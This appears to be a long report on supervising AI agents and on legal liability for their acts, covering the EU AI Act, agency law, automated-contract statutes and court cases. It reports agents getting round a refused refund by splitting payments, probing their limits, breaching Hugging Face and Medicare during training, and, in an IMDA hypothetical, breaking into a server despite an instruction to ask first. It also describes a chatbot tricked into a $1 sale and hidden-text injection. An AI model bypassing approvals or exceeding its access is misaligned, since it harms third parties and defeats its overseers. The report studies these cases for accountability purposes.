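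American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, however much of the flight is automated. Elish objects that although designers have distributed control between people and machines, "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". Her complaint is about how much control the pilot has, whereas the proportional view is about how much of the work the pilot does. If an autopilot flies the first ten hours of an eleven-hour flight, a well-trained pilot with clear instruments would still be at fault for ignoring a warning in the last hour.

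In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault but that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. They also reported that the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The driver's inattention and Uber's decision to turn off the automatic braking both need explaining.

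Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses while it indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The public blamed the software and the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents had been investigated for months before they became widely known, and that the technician could detect the fault only from patients' reports of pain. Operators are more likely to be blamed when blame starts before the investigation and when they were visibly doing something at the time.

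### What a supervisor needs

To supervise an AI agent properly, a person needs information, time, competence and the power to refuse. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information, and the Air France pilots lacked practice. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds for each claim lacks time. The shop's clerk, who passes on the agent's refusals but can't change them, lacks power.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing overseers who have the expertise to judge the output and don't benefit from its approval. An employee whose bonus depends on closing refund requests quickly is a poor choice to check them. The paper also suggests having people regularly do the task without AI, so that they keep the skill to recognise mistakes.

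A person who can refuse an agent permission also needs to be able to end its task. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that AI agents are designed to look for alternative paths when someone denies them permission. If the manager refuses a $300 refund and the agent then pays $150 twice, the refusal has achieved nothing.

Whoever withholds one of these conditions should answer for the gap in supervision. If the shop's owner gives a clerk 500 refunds an hour to approve, the owner has to explain why anyone expected the clerk to catch mistakes. The clerk may still be partly to blame, since someone who knows they can't do the checking should say so if they safely can. But the clerk may be fired for objecting, while the owner can fix the problem by hiring a second reviewer or slowing the agent down.

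### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers, whom the Act calls providers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

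These duties cover information, competence and power fairly well. They cover time less clearly, because neither article limits how many decisions each reviewer handles, although "support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to do the work. Article 14 also matches the degree of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic opposes rules that would require this, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that position, but its evidence on tired reviewers supports the argument.

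The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to. The refund agent probably wouldn't count, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would.

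### Records that can support an explanation

How well a manager can explain a payment that went wrong depends on the record of it. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. A useful record of a refund would link the customer's request to the order, the version of the return policy, any approval and the payment.

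*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that existing logs often omit or poorly record approvals, retries and handoffs between agents. A log without retries might show one $200 payment but not the agent's two failed attempts to pay $400 just before it, so the manager would never learn that the agent had been testing its limit.

A log that helps an engineer fix a fault may not help a customer understand a decision. In regulated finance, lenders must be able to tell customers the main reasons for refusing them credit. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) found that none of the agent frameworks in one regulated finance deployment could produce a suitable record of each decision without extra software.

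A digital signature can reveal changes to a log, but someone who controls the log could delete entries and sign the shorter version. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore treats completeness as a separate requirement from integrity and considers what an independent record can add. The shop already has an independent record of payments, kept by the payment company. If that record contains 310 refunds and the agent's log contains 300, someone needs to explain the difference.

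The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Shi and DiFranzo warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that the system that took an action may also write the summary used to justify it. If the agent confused two customers, its summary may well repeat the mistake.

### Notice and a way to object

The customer who returned the coat knows that her $180 hasn't arrived, but she doesn't know that an AI agent handled her request or that it paid someone else. To challenge the mistake, she needs to know what happened, which organisation is responsible and who can correct it. A reference number would let the shop find the payment without showing her another customer's details.

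The AI Act gives some people in her position rights when a deployer uses a high-risk system on them. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that they must be told of the system's use, may ask the deployer for a clear explanation of its role in the decision, and may complain to a market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request human review of an adverse outcome "to the extent commercially reasonable", which leaves businesses some room to refuse.

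Public descriptions of AI agents contain little about any of this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it (of 63) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces of the agent's actions | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
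| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI design in general, not a working agent. Nearly half of the documents acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but they seldom offered those people a procedure. One researcher did the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed documents, so the counts don't measure how common these features are in products. A company may also describe its complaints process somewhere the study didn't cover.

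*The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked at 30 products and found that most don't by default tell users or third parties that they are AI. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill in. The shop can make up for some of this by telling customers that an AI agent settles refunds and giving them the name of a person who can reverse its decisions. This information matters most to people who never chose to deal with an agent, because they can't change the agent's settings or read its log.

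### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested these arrangements. One was a breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that agents in its own tests were the likely source.

OpenAI then had to answer to several audiences. Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI published its account alongside reports from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood. These organisations could examine the evidence and criticise the company, but they couldn't penalise it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

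In the Australian case, the victim didn't know to ask for an explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI says that no personal health records or sensitive data were involved. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts released later revealed delays in Canberra too.

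There were two failures in those twelve weeks. Until August, OpenAI's supervision had not detected what the model had done, so the company has to explain its monitoring. From August to 10 September, people at OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the Australian government. The AI model had no part in that delay, so OpenAI cannot excuse it by pointing to how much of the original work the model did.

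Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Checking the facts first is sensible for a day or two, but an organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't check its own systems for damage. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

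The hearing fits Bovens's definition of accountability closely. The committee could demand reasons and pass judgement even though it was not OpenAI's customer or principal, and its chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI could also face consequences, because the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to attend. Kwon apologised for the company, but his apology did not identify who had decided to wait.

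Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That may be prudent, because other people's agents could cause similar breaches on purpose, but the victims would then be paying for part of the supervision that OpenAI had failed to provide.

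Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. For earlier incidents, it has to rely on later review. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and is spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further cases.

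## When the law treats the agent's act as the principal's own

In law, attribution means treating an AI agent's act as the act of a person or organisation. A company can explain what its AI agent did and apologise for it, yet still deny that the act was legally its own.

The law attributes an agent's act to the principal entirely or not at all. Suppose a customer complains about a torn coat, the shop's refund agent offers her $150, and she accepts. The shop owes her the full $150 if the offer counts as its own, and nothing under the offer if it doesn't. No court would award her a ninth of the money on the ground that the manager took only one of the nine steps. Courts do sometimes divide a loss between several parties according to their fault, but they decide that separately from attribution.

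Attributing an agent's act to the principal doesn't imply that the principal is to blame, and some claims don't need attribution. For example, a person who sues the manager for setting up the agent carelessly is suing over the manager's own conduct.

### Authority and ratification

The law of agency developed around people who act for other people. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the case law. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, finds four elements in its definition of agency: the principal agrees that someone will act for them, that person acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has control, and the person agrees to act or performs the service.

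An AI agent can perform a service but can't consent to a legal relationship. The Restatement's commentary excludes computer programs from being principals or agents and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. Courts can therefore apply agency law to an AI agent only by analogy. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects courts to do so through three doctrines: actual authority, apparent authority and ratification.

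Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent it may do, expressly or by implication. The refund agent has express authority to pay up to $200. If it has also been refunding return postage for months, and the manager has seen this without objecting, it probably has implied authority to do that too. For a human agent, the test is what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. A court can't easily determine what software believed, so it would have to decide what a reasonable reader would take the instructions, settings and past practice to allow. That is easy for a $200 limit but much harder for an instruction to buy "boxes for winter coats".

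Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority. A shop that lets an AI agent settle refunds on its website gives customers good reason to believe this, so a limit on the agent's authority that customers can't see doesn't protect the shop. The doctrine suits AI agents better than actual authority does, because it depends on the shop's conduct and the customer's belief rather than the agent's state of mind.

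A principal can ratify an agent's act after it happens. If the buying agent orders 800 boxes instead of 500, and the manager notices and uses them all, the shop has adopted the order and must pay for 800. Ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, so a manager who never reads the log seems to benefit. The Restatement partly deals with this by letting a court find that a principal took the risk if they went ahead knowing they were missing facts.

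The analogy between human and AI agents is weakest when the agent has no authority of any kind. If a human agent makes a deal that doesn't bind the principal, the other side can usually sue the agent, who implicitly promised that they had authority to make it. An AI agent can't be sued and has no money, so an innocent outsider may have nobody to claim from if a court doesn't attribute the AI's act to the principal. This gives courts a reason to find authority in doubtful cases.

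### Statutes for automated contracts

American contract statutes avoid many of these difficulties by treating software as a tool. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for the states, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, as the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) words it. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

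Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' commentary counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. The drafters were mostly thinking of systems that reordered stock or took orders on a website, but they foresaw that programs might act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent."

The statute provides only limited relief for mistakes. Under Section 10, a customer who typed 100 instead of 10 may be able to cancel the order if the shop's system gave her no chance to correct the error. The section covers errors that individuals make themselves when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't cover a customer whose own AI agent orders 100.

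The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but it deals with attribution more directly than the American statutes do. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attribution. If they haven't, an automated system's action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court cannot refuse attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

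UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law (2025) explains that the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the refund example, all three point to the shop, even if a software company runs the agent on its own servers. The shop doesn't need to have known about the particular refund. It keeps any claim it has against the software company, because the Model Law doesn't deal with that relationship.

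The guide separates attribution from liability. Article 7 attributes an action to a person, and other law determines the legal consequences. If the refund agent agrees to pay $150, attribution makes this the shop's agreement, but contract law still determines whether the agreement is valid. Article 10 adds that using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone for breaking a legal rule.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits the risk for the person using the system. The other party can't rely on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a shop's agent offers $15,000 for a $150 coat, the customer can hardly claim she thought the shop meant it. If the agent offers $170, she probably can.

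### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. But Air Canada's policy required people to apply before they flew, and the airline refused to pay him.

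In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline's chatbot was part of its website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

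Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. A company that wants customers to check an AI agent's statements therefore has to do more than publish the right answer on another page.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. This is narrower than automatic liability for whatever a company's chatbot says, which is how people often cite the case. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it had little chance of showing that it had been careful. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. The chatbot also only gave information and didn't sell the ticket or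 pay out any money.

### Whose knowledge counts when a program trades

Attribution is harder when a legal rule depends on what someone knew. Under contract law in Singapore and England, a party generally can't enforce a contract if it knew the other party was mistaken about the terms. When a program makes the contract, a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

One example is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. B2C2's programmer had set the program to quote 10 bitcoin for one ether when there was too little market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data, and most offers disappeared from the market. The exchange's software then forced two other customers to buy ether at about B2C2's emergency price, roughly 250 times the market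 rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

No human at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had foreseen that someone would accept the emergency price only by mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he hadn't. He had set the price to protect B2C2 if its data failed. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

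Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times the market rate was a serious error. UNCITRAL's optional article 8 is closer to Mance's approach, because it also covers what the other party ought to have known.

The majority's test works for B2C2's program because it was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so the programmer's choices fixed what it would do. A modern AI agent, however, can choose a price that nobody wrote down. The engineers who trained its language model don't know the coat business, and the shop manager who wrote its instructions may not understand the model. Suppose a supplier mistakenly offers the buying agent 500 boxes for $3, and the agent notes in its log that the price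 must be an error but orders them anyway. No human has read the log, so on a strict reading of the majority's test, the shop did not know about the error. If a clerk had noticed it, the law would normally treat the clerk's knowledge as the shop's.

UNCITRAL considered writing a rule for such cases but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which they deployed it, which resembles the majority's approach in *Quoine*. When an AI agent reads and records information in ordinary language, it would be sensible to treat what it recorded as available to its principal. Otherwise a shop could profit from errors that a human buyer would have had to point out.

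### Workday as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff uses agency law against the agent instead of the principal. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used it and was rejected every time. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

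Federal law bans employment discrimination by employers and by "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue the argument that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. This argument avoids the objection that software can't consent or be sued, because the alleged agent is the company rather than its software.

Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Chang's essay puts a database supplier that doesn't score applicants in the first category and Workday in the second. The software's contribution matters only as a threshold. Once the software contributes enough, its supplier can become liable too, and the employer isn't released, so more automation can increase the number of parties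 liable for a decision. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes the court's concern that employers might otherwise "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" hiring to a third party.

The theory is weakest on control. A principal is supposed to control its agent, but an employer can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, override individual results, audit them or cancel the contract. A client can't direct a lawyer's professional judgement either, yet the lawyer is still the client's agent. This answer is reasonable, but almost every customer can cancel a contract or ignore a supplier's advice. So the argument relies heavily on the other half of the test, which is that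 the supplier takes a real part in the decision.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The problem of knowledge in *Quoine* is much smaller here, because a court can measure the software's effects without determining what anyone knew or intended.

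The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated, or finally ruled that it was the employers' agent. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants with age claims to proceed together, and more than 15,000 joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes. They argued that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

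Workday says that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it also says that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, many rejections may have had nothing to do with the software. The court has not accepted these arguments. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

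### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, enacted by AB 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law was largely preventive. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used this defence successfully, and gave Air Canada as one that had tried. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would also exclude legitimate evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified what defendants can still argue:

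- something other than their conduct or their AI system caused the harm
- they could not have foreseen the harm
- another person or organisation was partly or wholly at fault
- any other affirmative defence applies, for example that the claim came too late

Suppose the courier whose network the refund agent brought down sues the shop in California. The manager can't argue in defense that the agent acted alone, but can argue that nobody running a coat shop could have foreseen the outage, and can point to the developer's fault. Much of the same evidence, including proof that nobody told the agent to touch the network, would support either the barred defense or the argument about foreseeability. The manager can use that evidence to show what they could have known, but not to claim that the agent's independence is an excuse in itself.

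AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, so the courier would still have to prove every part of its case, including carelessness if it sued for negligence. A careful user can win, so the law doesn't support the claim that a principal answers for everything an AI agent does. But it rules out the simplest form of the proportional view, because a defendant can't reduce their liability merely by showing how much the AI system did by itself.

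### Duties that come with a signature

Lawyers call some duties non-delegable. A person with such a duty may delegate any or all of the work but still answers for whether it was done properly.

A lawyer's signature on a court document creates a non-delegable duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every filing in a federal civil case. By presenting the filing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility as personal and non-delegable. A later amendment normally makes the law firm jointly responsible with the signer.

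*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely reported AI case, shows how this works. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court. The signature made LoDuca responsible for the filing, although he had done almost none of the research, had not used ChatGPT and had not checked the citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented cases after the other side questioned them.

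Courts have since imposed heavier penalties. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to another firm, which put the outline's invented citations into a brief without checking them. A special master, a lawyer appointed to help the court, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one of them added invented citations from ChatGPT. She reprimanded all three publicly because she thought fines were not deterring people. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

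Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-fabricated material in court filings. It contained more than 500 decisions by November 2025 and has kept growing. The count covers many countries and includes people who represented themselves, so it isn't a count of sanctioned lawyers. It also excludes fabrications that nobody noticed.

Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, so a lawyer may be excused for missing a subtle error in a real judgment. But checking that a case exists takes a minute or two, and there is rarely a good reason to skip it. A lawyer who signs a brief makes the same certification whether an AI agent drafted all of it or only added two citations.

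The rule works well because the lawyer can check the work before signing. Requiring a personal signature on each of 10,000 actions a day would be much less fair, because the signer would resemble Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for what an automated system did when they had little control over it. Most people who use AI agents have no such professional duty.

### Exceeding instructions and falling for a trick

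Suppose the refund agent ignores its $200 limit and promises a customer a full $300 refund for a damaged coat. The agent had no actual authority to promise that much. But the customer didn't know about the limit and the amount was reasonable, so she can probably rely on apparent authority, which would require the shop to pay even though it forbade the promise. A human clerk who made the same promise would usually bind the shop too.

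The principal isn't bound if the customer knows that the agent has no authority to make the deal. In December 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call this a legally binding offer. The dealer didn't honour it, and no court considered the case. A court would very probably have sided with the dealer, because the visitor had told the chatbot to agree with everything he said and could not seriously have believed that the dealer wanted to sell at that price. Similarly, a customer who tricks an AI agent by hiding an instruction in a refund request can't rely on the authority the agent seemed to have.

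The hardest cases involve two innocent parties. Say a fraudster plants hidden text on a packaging review site, and the text leads the manager's buying agent to order 5,000 boxes instead of 500. The seller is honest and often ships 5,000 boxes at a time. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. Its article 8 covers interference by third parties, but it helps the shop only if the seller knew or should have known that the shop didn't expect the order. This seller neither knew nor should have known, so the order probably stands.

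That seems harsh on a manager who may have done nothing wrong, but someone has to bear the loss if the fraudster can't be found. The shop chose to use the agent and could have capped its orders, while the seller could do little except question every large purchase. The shop's legal responsibility goes further than the manager's moral responsibility. It follows from the decision to use the agent, as the rival to the proportional view implies, but it doesn't depend on whether that decision was bad.

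### Payments the customer says were never authorised

A customer may be bound by a purchase and still dispute the payment with the bank, under separate rules. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers from unauthorised transfers out of their bank accounts. The regulation implementing the Act defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A consumer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card usually loses no more than $50.

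An AI agent isn't a person, so it fits this definition badly. If a consumer tells an agent to spend up to $100 on shoes and it spends $400, the bank can argue that the consumer made the payment with a tool. The consumer also has the shoes, which looks like a benefit. The regulation excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login details to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. A bank could argue by analogy that someone who gives an AI agent their login details takes the same risk.

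The consumer has a better case if a criminal takes over the agent and sends money to himself, because the criminal is a person, he has no authority, and the consumer gets nothing. American regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised when a thief tricks a consumer into revealing login details and then uses them, but generally not when the thief tricks the consumer into sending the money personally. A deceived AI agent falls between these cases, because the criminal doesn't access the account himself but the consumer doesn't decide to pay him either. Treating the payment as unauthorised seems fairer, since the consumer made no decision that the criminal could have influenced, but the rules were not written with this case in mind.

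Credit cards have a different test. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use doesn't count as unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Disputes over charges therefore involve agency law. A shopping agent that spends $400 instead of $100 may look authorised to a seller who sees a valid card and an ordinary order.

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the bank has to show that the payment was authenticated, and its record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. If an agent made a $400 payment, a signed mandate with a $100 limit would help the payer by showing that they had agreed to pay only up to $100.

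The American consumer rules don't cover the shop's business account. If the shop and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the shop generally bears the loss from a transfer that passes. An AI agent using the shop's own credentials will pass the procedure, so the shop will generally bear the loss from the agent's transfers too.

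## Dividing liability between user, deployer and developer

When a court treats an AI agent's act as a shop's own, the shop may still be able to recover part of the loss from others. The company that trained the model, the company that turned it into a product and the person who gave it the task may all have contributed to the harm. Victims can often sue any of them, and courts can divide the damages among them.

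### A class booking that ends in a break-in

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives to work through a hypothetical case. In IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a woman called Alice tells an AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her phone number and card details are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The assistant breaks into Z's servers to get them, which causes further downtime and exposes other people's documents. Some of those people lose money to identity thieves.

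Alice had told the assistant to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. In its written reasoning, the assistant described the break-in as such a step, but added that she would be asleep and the class might fill up.

Company Y built the assistant on another company's model and runs it as a service, so it is the deployer. It warns in its terms that the assistant may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Z has no contract with Company Y or the model's developer, so Z would probably sue them for negligence.

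It isn't clear that Company Y owed Z a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and Company Y's only link to Z is that one of its users stores a file with Z. If that were enough, Company Y would owe a duty to almost everyone on the internet. IMDA's group considered the counterargument that companies release these products for use at scale and know they will have to fix security flaws, so they should have strangers in mind. Carmakers owe a duty to pedestrians they have never met, but courts accept such duties more readily for physical injury than for financial loss, and most of the loss here is financial.

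Whether anyone breached a duty depends on what each party controlled.

| Party | What a court might expect of it | What helps its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training against illegal acts, and a warning about how often the model ignores instructions | It can't see how Company Y or Alice uses the model |
| Supplier of the browser tool | Blocking sites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly |
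| Company Y | Testing whether the assistant obeys users, and a working approval step | It warned users about unexpected actions |
| Alice | Clear instructions and some supervision | She told the assistant to ask first, every time |
| Z | Ordinary security | It met the industry standard |

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". By that standard she did well, since having to watch the assistant at midnight would defeat the purpose of having one. Company Y's position looks weaker because the only safeguard against the break-in was a sentence in Alice's prompt, which the assistant could ignore. Company Y could have built an approval step that the assistant had no way to bypass.

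To prove causation, Z has to show that better precautions would have made a difference. The assistant's reasoning helps Alice, because an assistant that disregarded one instruction would probably have disregarded a better-worded one. But such reasoning is text the model generates, and it may not reflect what produced the action. The other evidence is in the companies' training data, code and logs. Some members of the group thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to pinpoint what had gone wrong, while others thought this was an ordinary difficulty that courts could manage.

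Z must also show that the type of harm was foreseeable. As with moral blame, nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A company that runs a trading agent can expect it to cause losses through bad trades, so the company may be liable if the agent causes losses by stealing from other accounts instead. Z could argue similarly that an assistant with access to a browser might foreseeably cause someone financial loss. The companies would answer that nobody expects a cyberattack from a booking assistant. Some members of the group thought that everybody now knows AI agents are unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk. That goes too far for Alice, who could hardly have guessed at a break-in, but it is more convincing for developers, especially since the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility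 for AI agents* (2026) dates the Singapore paper to 20 May, so the group didn't have that example.

The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, Z and the people whose documents leaked would then bear the loss. The group didn't agree on whether that is acceptable. Its members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody from a consumer organisation.

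### Liability for a defective product

Strict liability doesn't require the victim to prove carelessness. Under product liability, its most familiar form, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. Singapore has such rules only for a few situations, and they don't cover losses from AI systems.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity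 makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Even so, the directive would do little for the victims in the Singapore case. Only individuals can claim, so Z could not. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work, but not money lost to an identity thief. If the assistant had deleted someone's family photographs instead of exposing their documents, that person could claim.

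Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict it. A developer could use this defence for truly new behaviour, which is where the Singapore group found negligence law weakest. The directive therefore helps victims mainly by making proof easier, and it also stops manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract. It doesn't make Alice liable, and a shop that merely uses an AI agent isn't its manufacturer, though a company that substantially modifies one can be.

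### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose Z loses $100,000 and sues Alice, Company Y and the model developer. This time Alice had told the assistant to get her into the class "whatever it takes". The court finds Company Y 60 per cent at fault, the model developer 30 per cent and Alice 10 per cent. How much each pays depends on whether they are severally liable, so that each owes Z only their own share, or jointly and severally liable, so that Z can collect the full $100,000 from any one of them.

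| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | Z collects $60,000 from Company Y, $30,000 from the developer and $10,000 from Alice | Z can collect $100,000 from any one of them, who can then recover the others' shares |
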